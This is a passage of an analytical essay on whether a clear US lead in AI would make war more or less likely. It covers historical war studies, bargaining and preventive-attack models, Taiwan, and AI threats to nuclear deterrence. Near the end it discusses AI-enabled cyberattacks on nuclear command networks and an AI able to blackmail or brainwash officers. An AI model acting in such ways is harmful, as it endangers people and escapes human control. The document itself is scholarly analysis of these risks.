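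The wide availability of cheap open models weakens the idea of a clear leader, and comparing only two countries misses this. The United States could be far ahead of China while dozens of other governments use open models only a few months behind the frontier. It would clearly lead in making the best AI without having much control over who uses very good AI. That control would increase if open models fell far behind or Chinese developers stopped releasing them.

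### Whether months could become decisive

The strongest objection to Ding's theory is that AI, unlike electricity, may be able to improve itself. Anthropic argues that a lead in compute compounds because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, which make every chip more useful. As AI does more of the research, the developer with the best model can also use it to help build the next one.

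How much a head start matters depends on whether progress speeds up. Suppose two countries' AI systems double in ability every six months and one country is six months ahead. The leader stays twice as capable as its rival. Now suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the last. The leader's systems will have doubled in ability five times in less than 12 months, while its rival's, which started six months later, will not have finished their first doubling. The leader is then more than 16 times as capable, even though it is still only six months ahead.

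Nobody knows whether AI research would behave like this. Forethought found that runaway growth is harder to achieve than some models imply, which is one reason for doubt. Experiments take time and chips even when AI designs them, and easy discoveries run out. The calculation also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader, but Chinese developers have learned a great deal from American models. To prevent this, a company might keep its best systems secret, and other countries could then only guess at its government's lead.

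Self-improvement would also avoid part of the delay that Ding describes. A company can put thousands of AI systems to work as researchers in its own data centres without retraining the rest of the country. But an army would still have to build, test and learn to use whatever those systems designed. A decisive lead in cyberattacks could come quickly, because software doesn't have to be manufactured, while one in finding submarines would take longer.

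The two views make different predictions about what happens once AI does most AI research. If leads compound, the leader should speed up, and its rival should take longer to match each new generation of models. If Ding is right, countries' economic and military gains should depend mainly on how widely they use AI, even when one country has much better models. Up to the summer of 2026, the evidence didn't favour compounding. Open models were catching up faster, and the British estimate of the gap in hacking had shrunk.

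The November controls make the next year harder to interpret, because they could widen the gap even without self-improvement. The best way to tell the two causes apart is to look at which side has changed speed, since controls can slow China but do little to speed up American research. If the best American scores rose much faster than 14 points a year, without a matching surge in compute or in the number of human researchers, that would be good evidence that AI was accelerating its own development. Showing that the lead was becoming decisive would also require evidence that the new models gave their owner abilities that rivals couldn't match by making better use of older ones.

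## What past wars show about one leading power and several rivals

Supporters of a clear AI leader and supporters of parity both appeal to history. Political scientists have listed nearly every war between states since 1816, usually defining a war as a conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Some study which pairs of states fight each other, and their findings give some support to the case for a clear leader. Others compare how much war there was when one, two or several states were far stronger than the rest. Their results are harder to interpret because they depend on which wars are counted.

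### Which pairs of states fight

In *Dangerous Dyads*, Bremer (1992) compared all pairs of states between 1816 and 1965. When he examined possible causes of war separately, pairs with roughly equal power fought more often than unequal pairs. When he considered the causes together, the lack of an overwhelming advantage on one side still mattered, but it ranked only fifth of six, while a shared border ranked first.

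Wars between states are also rare. The political scientist J. David Singer counted 50 in the same 150 years, or one every three years worldwide. Even if a condition doubled the risk for an average pair of states, that pair would still be very unlikely to fight in any given year.

*Dangerous Dyads Revisited* (Buhaug 2005) repeated Bremer's analysis with newer data and with methods that account for one year of peace making the next more likely. The results were broadly similar, except that Bremer's finding that democracies are generally more peaceful depended on how he had measured democracy. This weakens the case for trusting a country that leads in AI mainly because it is democratic.

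Organski and Kugler asked a narrower question in 1980, looking only at the few strongest states since 1860 and measuring power by national income. In their data, contenders for first place did not fight when one was well ahead, or when they were level and neither was overtaking the other. When one was overtaking the other, they fought about half the time. This pattern comes from only about 20 observations, but if it is real, the danger comes from overtaking, and two rivals that stay level may be fairly safe. Tests on Europe between 1648 and 1815 also found that great-power war was most likely when a challenger caught up with the dominant state, counting its allies' strength as well as its own.

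Douglas Gibler thinks parity may have nothing to do with whether states fight. New states tend to appear in clusters, as they did in South America when Spanish rule collapsed. Neighbours that form at the same time start out about equally strong, often with unsettled borders to fight over. Gibler found in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* (2017) that the link between parity and military disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappears once he accounts for the conditions in which states were formed. He also found no link between parity and war, and credits a colleague with pointing out that most wars are between unequal states or coalitions.

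If Gibler is right, much of the evidence that preponderance keeps the peace comes from new neighbouring states disputing their borders, and it has little bearing on the United States and China. That wouldn't show that parity is safer, though.

Hegre's *Gravitating toward War* treats conflict a little like gravity, with the risk rising with the size of the two states and falling with the distance between them. Larger states are more able to fight and have more reasons to do so. If a leader grows while its rival doesn't, the two become less equal, which may reduce the risk of war, but the leader also becomes more powerful, which may raise it.

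*Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reported no consensus on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to set off a dispute. According to its subtitle, researchers have forgotten the "loss-of-strength gradient", the tendency of military power to weaken with distance from home. For example, the United States may have much stronger armed forces than China overall but little or no advantage in the waters around Taiwan. A dataset of national totals would still record that as preponderance.

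### How peaceful American dominance was

Wohlforth predicted in 1999 that a world with one superpower would be peaceful. Twelve years later, Nuno Monteiro answered in *Unrest Assured* that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War ended. Those 22 years accounted for more than a quarter of the country's time at war, though they made up less than a tenth of its history.

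Monteiro also found that between 1816 and 1945, when there were several great powers, each spent an average of 18 per cent of its years at war. The two superpowers averaged 16 per cent during the Cold War, and the United States spent 59 per cent of its years at war afterwards.

The jump from 16 to 59 per cent exaggerates the change, because the Cold War figure is an average of two countries and the later one covers only the United States, the more interventionist of the two. Monteiro counts 14 years of superpower war between 1946 and 1989. Even if all 14 were American, the United States would have been at war for 32 per cent of that period, and the later share would still be nearly double.

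Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, praised Monteiro's theory but rejected his description of the years since 1990 as violent. He wrote that they had been the most peaceful since the seventeenth century, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of people killed or the chance that any one state was at war. He called Monteiro's figures "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". The figures support this, since 11 of the 13 war years fall between 2001 and 2011.

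Both can be right, because Wohlforth's prediction was mainly about wars between great powers, and Monteiro agrees that such wars cannot happen while there is only one great power. Monteiro is writing about the other kinds of war. During the Cold War, a small state threatened by one superpower could look to the other for protection, but a small state that defies a lone superpower has no such protector. It can't be sure what the superpower intends, so it may try to build stronger weapons, and the superpower may attack to stop it. Or the small state may gamble that the superpower will tolerate a local land grab, as Iraq did when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

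Monteiro adds that the leader can't avoid the problem by staying out of other regions, because other major powers might then fight one another. Wohlforth concedes this, accepting that his earlier theory was incomplete and that peace among the major powers also requires the leader to keep providing security in important regions.

Monteiro and Wohlforth still disagree about how much the structure of the international system explains. In a later book, Monteiro connects the wars over Kuwait and Kosovo and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq to American preponderance. Wohlforth finds it hard to see how a theory about the distribution of power accounts for al-Qaeda and the Taliban. He also points out that the costliest fighting was against insurgents, after the governments in Kabul and Baghdad had changed. He hoped the United States would learn from Iraq to intervene less, as it had after Vietnam.

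For AI, the point of agreement matters more than the disagreement. If a clear AI leader followed the same pattern, it might face no challenge from China or Russia and still go to war with weaker states, perhaps more often if machines did more of the fighting. The world would not be safer for people in those states. The United States used Claude to help choose targets in Iran in February 2026, which fits this pattern, but one case proves little, and the United States fought weaker states long before it had AI.

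The absence of great-power war after 1990 is also weak evidence for the benefits of a single leader, because the United States and the Soviet Union hadn't fought each other directly in the previous 45 years either. In *Bipolarity and War*, Wayman studied the major powers from 1816 to 1965 and found that wars tended to be smaller when two states held most of the power, but more likely when the major powers were divided into two alliance blocs. The safety of a balance between the United States and China may therefore depend less on how strong each is than on whether every other country has to choose a side.

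### Arms races and war

Historians have drawn opposite lessons from the two world wars. According to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, thought the arms race had made war inevitable in 1914. The peacemakers of 1919 agreed and made disarmament an aim of the League of Nations. In the 1930s, however, the problem seemed to be that Britain, France and the United States had armed too slowly to stop Germany, Italy and Japan.

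Michael Wallace began the modern statistical debate in 1979, when he looked at 99 serious disputes and found that those preceded by an arms race nearly always ended in war. Paul Diehl tried to repeat the analysis in 1983 but couldn't reproduce Wallace's measure of an arms race. The measure could also count one country's build-up as a race, and Wallace had split the world wars into many separate pairs of countries, so most of his evidence came from those two wars. Diehl's own count showed no clear effect. In 1997 Susan Sample tried several combinations of the rival measures and datasets. The last row shows the result of one combination, which covered disputes between major states.

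| Study | Disputes with an arms race that became wars | Disputes without an arms race that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample (1997) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

By Sample's figures, an arms race roughly triples the chance that a dispute will become a war, but about three-quarters of disputes during arms races still end without war.

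All three studies begin with disputes, so they leave out any arms race that deterred both sides from starting one. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by identifying arms races among long-standing rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. Rivals in an arms race had more disputes and wars, and there was no sign that arming had deterred anyone.

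Arms races may still only accompany hostility, without causing war. Two governments that expect to fight will buy weapons, and may then fight for the reasons they had all along. Gibler and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its escalation to war as different processes, and they still found a link between arms races and war. But no dataset can fully measure how much two governments fear each other, and scholars still disagree about whether arms races are a cause of the danger or a symptom. A mutual slowdown in AI would reduce the danger if the race itself creates it, but would leave the dispute over Taiwan as dangerous as before if the race is a symptom. Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, found that disputes over territory were much more likely to escalate than others under almost all conditions.

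The best evidence on the other side is about military spending in general. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and João Monteiro (2025) used data on 161 countries over 75 years and found no rise in conflict in the first few years after a country spent more. Ten years after a 12 per cent increase, conflict was about 2 per cent less likely than average. Most of that drop came from fewer civil wars, and they found no significant effect on direct conflict between two states. Higher spending also went with more deaths in the wars that did happen. These results are hard to compare with the arms-race studies, because a country can raise its military budget without any rival doing the same.

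### Why nuclear weapons change the results

Sample found that mutual military build-ups made war more likely between two major states and between two minor ones, but not when a major state faced a minor one. Among major states, the pattern disappeared after the Second World War.

The earlier bargaining example suggests why. Two states fought over a 100-point prize because each thought it had a 70 per cent chance of winning and war would do each of them only 10 points of damage. Suppose the damage to each were 60 points instead. Each would then expect only 10 points from fighting. They would still be just as wrong about the odds, but both would prefer any division that gave each of them more than 10 points to war.

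A nuclear war would destroy far more than either side could gain. Between nuclear powers, then, it may not matter much who is ahead or whether they agree about it, as long as each can still retaliate. This weakens the historical argument for a clear leader, because misjudging who is ahead, the mistake a clear lead would prevent, is already much less likely to start a war. It also weakens the argument that parity keeps the peace.

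James Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) identifies only two facts that clearly support the theory that war is more likely when attacking is easy. Neighbours fight more, and the major powers have had a long peace since nuclear weapons were developed. But American alliances and the memory of two world wars date from the same years, and there are too few great powers to separate their effects from those of nuclear weapons.

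Nuclear weapons haven't stopped their owners from fighting with conventional ones. In *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling*, Park (2026) argues that the threshold for conventional war had fallen by 2025, when India and Pakistan clashed on their border, Israel fought Iran, and Russia continued its war in Ukraine. Wohlforth described the period a decade before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and these conflicts make his description look dated.

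### What carries over to AI

The world has had one unipolar period since modern states emerged, and one country has led it. *Unrest Assured* says the period is too short to test theories of this kind. A single long war can fill half of its 22 years, so the years can't be treated as 22 separate observations. Because the United States has always chosen to dominate rather than withdraw, nobody has seen what happens when a lone superpower stays out of other countries' disputes. A Chinese lead, or an American lead under a government that cared less about allies, would be a new case.

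The usual measure of power is also poorly suited to this question. Most of these studies use the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a state's share of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel output, energy use, military personnel and military spending. By 2007 this index put China well ahead of the United States, though few people at the time believed it was. A lead in frontier AI would barely change a country's score. Data centres would add a little to its energy use, but the models themselves would have no effect until they changed its industry or armed forces.

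Distance may also matter less. A shared border was the strongest predictor of war in Bremer's study, partly because armies have to travel. A cyberattack can reach a distant country as easily as a neighbour. The United States and China could therefore have some of the conflicts that neighbours have, although an invasion of Taiwan would still depend on ships.

Speed is the hardest part of AI competition to compare with past wars. Lewis Fry Richardson, who pioneered the mathematical study of arms races, suspected that the dangerous ones were those that kept accelerating. Later researchers have mostly measured how fast rivals were arming, not whether the pace was increasing, so his idea remains largely untested. That idea may be the most relevant one for AI, because no earlier military technology could help design its own successor. Steel mills and battleships took years to build, and Gibler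 found that differences in strength between states barely change over time. We can't learn from such slow changes how a government would react if its rival pulled far ahead within a few months.

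## Whether a rival would attack before falling too far behind

Before a country gains a clear lead in AI, there is a period when its rivals can see the lead coming and can still try to stop it. This period may be more dangerous than the close race before it or the settled hierarchy after it. Formal models of war help explain the danger and identify the conditions necessary for a rival to attack.

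### Why bargaining can fail

Because war harms both sides, there should be a settlement that both prefer to fighting, as in the earlier example of a dispute over 100 points. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that most explanations of war ignore this. A full explanation has to show why a government that expected to gain from fighting couldn't get as much, or slightly more, by bargaining.

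Fearon found two convincing answers. One is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and have good reasons to bluff. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives the example of Soviet air parades in which the same planes reportedly circled round out of sight and flew past again.

The other answer is the commitment problem, which is a rising state's inability to bind itself not to exploit its future strength. A rising state doesn't want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it should be willing to make concessions to keep the peace. Its growth alone therefore doesn't explain why a declining state would start a preventive war, though people often say it does. The rising state can make some concessions immediately, but it can only promise later ones, and once it is strong nobody can make it keep that promise.

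Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 point today and 4 points in the future. The declining state has an even chance of winning a war now, but only a one-in-ten chance later, when its rival has much better AI. A war takes *c* points from each side and settles the dispute for good.

If the declining state fights now, it expects half of all 5 points minus the cost of fighting, or 2.5 − *c*. If it waits, it can get at most 1 point today, even if its rival concedes everything. Later, it can fight for a tenth of the remaining 4 points, which is worth 0.4 − *c*, or give in and get nothing. Its rival has no reason to offer more than the better of those two outcomes.

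| Cost of war (*c*) | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.3 | Fight |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | Fight |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Wait |

The declining state chooses peace over attack once the damage it would suffer from war reaches 1.5 points. Nuclear war would do far more damage than that, which is the best reason to doubt that China or the United States would openly attack the other over AI. When war would do little damage, though, the declining state attacks even if its rival offers it everything in dispute today. If the damage were 0.1 points, it would need to be sure of getting 1.4 of the 4 future points to stay at peace, but its rival can hold it to 0.3 once power has shifted.

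### Why speed matters as much as size

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out a general condition for this kind of failure. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds what both sides save by not fighting.

If states care almost as much about the future as about the present, whether a declining state attacks depends on two quantities. Let *d* be the share of the disputed value that war would destroy, and let Δ be the coming fall in the declining state's chance of winning. It attacks if Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If its chance is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, then Δ is 0.4, and it attacks unless war would destroy at least 29 per cent of the disputed value. If the same fall comes in eight equal steps, war would have to destroy only about 5 per cent to prevent an attack at each step, because the two sides can adjust their bargain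 as they go.

An American lead that grew over a decade would therefore be much less dangerous than an equally large one that appeared within months. This is a problem for people who hope an intelligence explosion will produce a clear leader, because the speed that would make the lead decisive would also give rivals the strongest reason to prevent that lead.

The risk of attack also depends on who benefits from avoiding war. In the example, the rising state keeps everything that the two sides save by not fighting later. In Powell's model, the declining state keeps those savings. If we change the example to match, the declining state attacks only when the losses from fighting are below 0.55 points, instead of 1.5. A rival is therefore less likely to attack a leader that it can count on to leave it more of the savings.

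Powell also describes a reason for war that doesn't depend on a sudden shift in power. A state may decide that keeping up its defences forever will cost more than fighting once to try to remove the threat. A trailing country that had to spend heavily every year to avoid falling further behind in AI could eventually reason this way.

### What leaders would have to believe

Real leaders don't know any of these numbers. Before attacking, they would need to believe that a shift was coming, that it would be large, and that they could stop it. Doubt about any one of these may hold them back.

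In the row of the table where the loss from war is 1 point, a declining state whose attack is certain to work should fight only if it thinks the shift is more likely than not. If it is instead certain about the shift but not about the attack, it needs more than a 75 per cent chance of success, assuming that after a failed attack it keeps half of today's value, bears the full loss from war and gets nothing later. If it is unsure of both, it needs to be more confident still.

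In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model a state deciding whether to build up its strength when its rival may not be able to see what it is doing. If the rival can fully see a build-up, the threat of preventive war deters the state and there is peace. If the state can hide it, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rival finds out, and the rival, knowing this, may attack on weak evidence. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme.

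The peaceful half of their result resembles the hope behind mutual assured AI malfunction, the deterrence scheme of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). It may not carry over to AI, because a government can give up a bomb programme without hurting its economy. American companies build frontier AI mainly to sell it and would lose a great deal of money by stopping, so even a perfectly visible threat might not deter them.

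Chinese leaders also probably don't believe that a decisive shift is coming. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that scaling up language models will lead to superintelligence. Karl Mueller, in Perry World House and RAND's collection, suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, then copy the results and put them to better use. In that case, attacking American labs would destroy the research China hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI.

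Delaney estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that a country building superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. One reader of his essay replied that the chance was below 10 per cent because reliably disabling a nuclear arsenal is so hard. Another expected superintelligence to look to outsiders like a harmless commercial product whose military uses emerged gradually. Governments that agreed with either reader would have little reason to attack, even if Delaney turned out to be right.

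RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical Risks in a Race to AGI") argues that uncertainty about what AGI will do might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or close the danger is.

Timing makes an attack harder for a rival. Early in a project, an attack on chip supplies or half-built data centres could do lasting damage, but few leaders would yet be convinced they faced a mortal threat. By the time the evidence was overwhelming, the leading state might have copied its models to many sites and begun using them for defence. The danger is greatest when the rival's leaders are already frightened and an attack could still work, but that period may be short or may never come.

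### RAND's study of the AI race

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) give the fullest treatment of this question for AI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They consider how preventive war might arise in three scenarios and conclude that its probability is low in absolute terms.

According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, they think the risk depends on four things:

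- what kind of shift in power leaders expect;
- how well an attack or another preventive measure would work;
- how much it would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

The last of these is missing from the worked example, in which the stronger state is assumed to take whatever it can. A government that expected its rival to stay fairly decent could accept falling behind. "Conflict" here includes extreme demands as well as war, so a state might attack to avoid being blackmailed later.

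Burdette and Demelash think the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last. A RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) gives this a little support. Participants played senior American officials facing an AI crisis, and those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. However, players in an exercise don't have to live with the consequences of their choices.

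More surprisingly, Burdette and Demelash find preventive war more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as a way to prevent one. Most of the debate is about a desperate state that is falling behind, but here the attacker is the state that is ahead. The worked example gives a similar result. Suppose a monopolist has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war now and expects that to fall to 50 per cent when its rival gets AGI too. The monopolist gains from attacking as long as war costs less than 3.5 points, compared with 1.5 for the state that was falling from 50 to 10 per cent. It would also know from experience what AGI could do, and AGI might lower the cost of attacking.

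This finding weakens the case for a clear leader. Supporters accept that the race is dangerous but expect the world to become safer once somebody wins. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the winner may be tempted to attack anyone who comes close to catching up. The danger would pass only when the leader felt secure in its lead or when others had caught up without a war.

Sabotage and other attacks short of war are more likely than war, since the attacker loses far less than 1.5 points if they stay small and secret. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a game-theoretic study of the United States and China, Root (2026) found that mutual sabotage is the equilibrium when the two play only once, meaning that neither can do better by changing its choice alone. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly and can reward restraint. But a government that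 thought its rival was about to gain permanent dominance would expect little opportunity to be rewarded later.

### When leaders considered attacking nuclear programmes

The closest historical parallels are cases in which one state thought about destroying another's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. The United States considered doing this to China's programme in 1963 and 1964, as William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson described in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

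President Kennedy took China's nuclear programme very seriously. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against it or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. A 1964 State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September, President Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb the following month.

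American leaders were sure that China's first bomb would shift the balance of power, but their advisers didn't think the shift would be large, since the United States would still have far more nuclear weapons. The leaders also couldn't be confident that an attack would stop China from getting the bomb. American analysts expected the bomb to use plutonium, and they learned only from the test's debris that it had used enriched uranium. An attack based on their intelligence could have destroyed the wrong facilities.

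Other cases fit the idea that the harm an attacker expects to suffer matters most. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The Clinton administration considered striking North Korea's reactor in 1994, but North Korea could have shelled Seoul in reply, and the United States and North Korea negotiated instead. In 1969, after border clashes with China, Soviet officials sounded out other governments about a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. China already had a small arsenal by then, and the Soviet Union didn't attack.

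History gives less support to the idea that a monopolist is especially likely to attack. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some Americans argued for preventive war against the Soviet Union, and President Truman rejected it. But the American arsenal was small in those years, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe, and American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb several years later than it came. A state with a monopoly on superintelligence might have none of those reasons to hold back.

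In this record, leaders have mostly attacked countries that couldn't hit back hard. An open attack on the United States, China or Russia over AI would therefore be unprecedented. The record is less reassuring about covert sabotage, which several states have used against nuclear programmes, and about attacks on smaller countries that might one day try to build powerful AI.

### Taiwan

If fear of falling behind in AI leads to war between the United States and China, Taiwan is the most likely place for it to start. Both countries' militaries already prepare for a war over the island, and its chip factories give both sides more to gain or lose there.

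Taiwan raises another commitment problem that Powell discusses, in which the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. His examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. Giving it up makes the next demand harder to resist. Fearon had shown that this needn't lead to war if each small concession shifts power only slightly. The danger comes from a sudden shift in power, and Powell adds that the shift has to be fairly large. Control over Taiwan's chip industry might shift power that much, so Washington can't easily offer Beijing concessions over the island in exchange for peace.

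There are some strong reasons to think AI makes a Chinese attack on Taiwan, or a blockade of it, more likely. The American export controls of November 2026 have further reduced China's access to the best chips, so China has less to lose if Taiwan's chip factories stop, while American developers depend on those factories for almost everything they plan to build. Mueller compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player willing to give up a rook to take the opponent's queen. Fearon notes in Perry World House and RAND's collection that American bases in the western Pacific are vulnerable to Chinese missiles, which could give the side that strikes first an advantage. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears about a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

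The reasons against blockading or invading Taiwan are at least as strong. A blockade would cut off new chips, but the millions already in American data centres would keep running, so it would be a slow way to stop a project months from success. China couldn't simply take over the factories, which need Dutch machines, foreign materials and skilled engineers who might flee. Chinese industries also buy large numbers of less advanced chips from Taiwan. And an invasion would risk war with a nuclear power to delay a technology that Beijing may not think is decisive. Fearon expects AGI to help defenders more than attackers once both sides have it, because better surveillance and targeting do the most damage to forces that have to move in the open.

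Moving chip production to the United States would give Beijing less to gain by attacking Taiwan, but it would also give Washington less reason to defend the island. The years before the new factories were ready could be the most dangerous, because China would expect to lose its best means of slowing American AI soon.

A war over Taiwan wouldn't have to be about AI. Beijing's claim is much older than the chip industry, and it might attack because of Taiwanese politics or its own military readiness. Mueller points out that in such a war either side might attack the other's AI sector anyway, to weaken it or to force concessions. AI probably adds to the danger over Taiwan without being its main source.

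### What would ease the pressure

More openness about AI would make attacks based on ignorance less likely. But it would also show each side where to steal from the other and what to attack, and what they learned might frighten them. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler, until the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, couldn't see "any way of accommodating him". Britain's decision to go to war in 1939 was therefore not the result of knowing too little about him. Delaney also accepts that a country might become more worried, and more dangerous, when it found out how far its rival had got.

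Mueller advises a leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI to a nervous rival. This advice faces a dilemma that Clark draws from the RAND study. Officials who understand how powerful AI could become may be more likely to attack over it, but keeping them ignorant seems reckless. The US government also has less influence over expectations than AI companies do, which attract investment by raising them. Trump's decision to call all AI "super intelligence" also goes against Mueller's advice.

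Another option is to make an attack less useful. Burdette and Demelash favour the same kind of protection for data centres as Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller. But private companies may not want to pay for it, and construction would take years. A rival that feared being shut out might attack before the work was finished.

None of this deals with the commitment problem. Delaney argues that other countries would much prefer a guaranteed share of the wealth from superintelligence to risking nuclear war. But a leader with a decisive strategic advantage could break a promise to share that wealth without fear of punishment, just as it could break Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference.

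The leader could hand over something valuable in advance, such as chips, a share in its AI companies or access to its models, which would be harder to take back than a promise. But the gifts that would reassure a rival most would also help it catch up, and a leader that gave away enough of them would no longer have a clear lead. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue as long as both sides behave well. Such rewards give the weaker side a reason to keep the peace, but they do little to restrain a leader that no longer needs anything in return.

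AI might eventually make better guarantees possible. Delaney suggests reliable lie detection for leaders who sign treaties, or a superintelligence that refuses to help its own country dominate others. A lie detector could show only that a leader meant the promise when making it, and a successor might not intend to keep it. The superintelligence's refusal would be a stronger guarantee, but the rival would need to check that the leading country hadn't secretly trained another version without it. The leading country would therefore have to open its most valuable system to thorough inspection while the rival could still attack.

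## Nuclear deterrence and Russia's position as the trailing power

A state that falls behind in AI has less to fear if its nuclear weapons still protect it. Russia, which has at least as many warheads as the United States, is the clearest example. An AI leader could force Russia or China to give up something vital only if AI had weakened their second-strike capability and the leader was very sure of this.

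### How well a first strike would have to work

In Perry World House and RAND's collection, James Fearon sees two ways AI could undo nuclear deterrence. It could help a state destroy its rival's weapons before the rival fires them, or shoot down almost everything the rival fires. Fearon thinks neither is likely.

Suppose a state has 200 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95 per cent of them. Ten are left, and each could destroy much of a city. If the attacker's missile defences have an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one, two will get through on average, and there is only about an 11 per cent chance that none will.

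The table shows how much better the attack itself would have to be. It assumes that the attacker has the same chance against every warhead and that one failure doesn't make another more likely.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number left out of 200 | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | About 1 in 28,500 |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

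The attacker would also need to know which row described its situation. Fearon doubts that any AI could determine this, because the attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps and nobody could test it beforehand.

He mostly discusses first strikes and missile defences separately, which makes his case look a little stronger than it is. A strike that destroys 99 per cent of the warheads, combined with a defence that stops 90 per cent of the rest, would be as effective as a strike that destroys 99.9 per cent. Even then, the attacker would have nearly a one-in-five chance of losing at least one city.

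### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

OpenAI's example of undersea sensing that advances ten times faster from 2030 is alarming because submarines last so long. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines, and the last should retire in the 2080s. By 2040, sensing would have reached a level otherwise expected in 2130. Pruet and colleagues calculate that before the last submarine is first deployed, the science would be 50 years ahead of what the navy should face at the end of that submarine's life. A navy can't easily rebuild a hull to make it quieter, but its rival can replace sensors every few years.

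Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration rather than a forecast. Even if the science advanced that fast, a state would still have to manufacture the sensors, spread them across the oceans and connect them to weapons that could reach every submarine at about the same time. Fearon expects this kind of work to remain slow because it involves thousands of small decisions by people and organisations that disagree.

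A state whose submarines were being hunted would have time to respond, and AI could help it too. It could use underwater drones as decoys or keep its submarines in waters it controls, as Russia already does with many of its submarines. Fearon relays Andrew Lim's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no foreign navy could follow.

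The attacker would also have to find missile trucks, airborne bombers and hidden stores of weapons. Missing one Chinese Jin-class submarine would leave up to 12 missiles, according to *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026). Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon cites, argues that no computer may be able to combine so many sensor readings into one reliable picture, and that defenders can use decoys to make the task as hard as they like. This argument is weaker than the one from missile counts, because AI often finds good answers to problems that are impossible to solve perfectly. But an attack based on a good answer might still leave ten warheads.

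### Missile defence and attacks on command systems

Small failures are a problem for missile defence too. A defender has to hit very fast objects, some of which are decoys, and hypersonic missiles can change course in flight. Fearon adds that nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. A state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a warhead across an ocean, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

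Some of Fearon's countermeasures, such as decoys and paper code tables, cost little, but others, such as new submarines and torpedoes, cost a great deal. His argument works as long as a state can afford to restore its ability to retaliate, and Russia and China probably could.

Cyberattacks on command systems are harder to dismiss, because a single flaw could let an attacker disable many weapons at once. Suppose an attack has a 95 per cent chance of disabling the whole command network and otherwise does nothing. The attacker would have a 95 per cent chance of complete success, compared with about 1 in 28,500 when it had to destroy the warheads one by one. But it would have a 5 per cent chance of facing all 200 warheads.

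Fearon replies that the victim could eventually restore its communications, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then. States can also disconnect nuclear systems from outside networks more thoroughly and protect radio orders with printed codes. He accepts that an AI able to brainwash or blackmail officers could defeat these precautions, but thinks such an AI would cause even bigger problems.

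He was writing in 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview showed how quickly a model could find software flaws and link them into an attack. Breaking into a browser is much easier than breaking into an isolated nuclear network, and the network's owner can use the same tools to repair it. But isolation isn't perfect protection, since Stuxnet reached Iranian centrifuges that had no connection to the internet.

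### Fear of a weakness that may not exist

Governments could believe that AI had made their nuclear forces vulnerable when it hadn't. Planners in Moscow and Beijing can read Aschenbrenner's claim that whoever leads in superintelligence might be able to disable a rival's nuclear forces.

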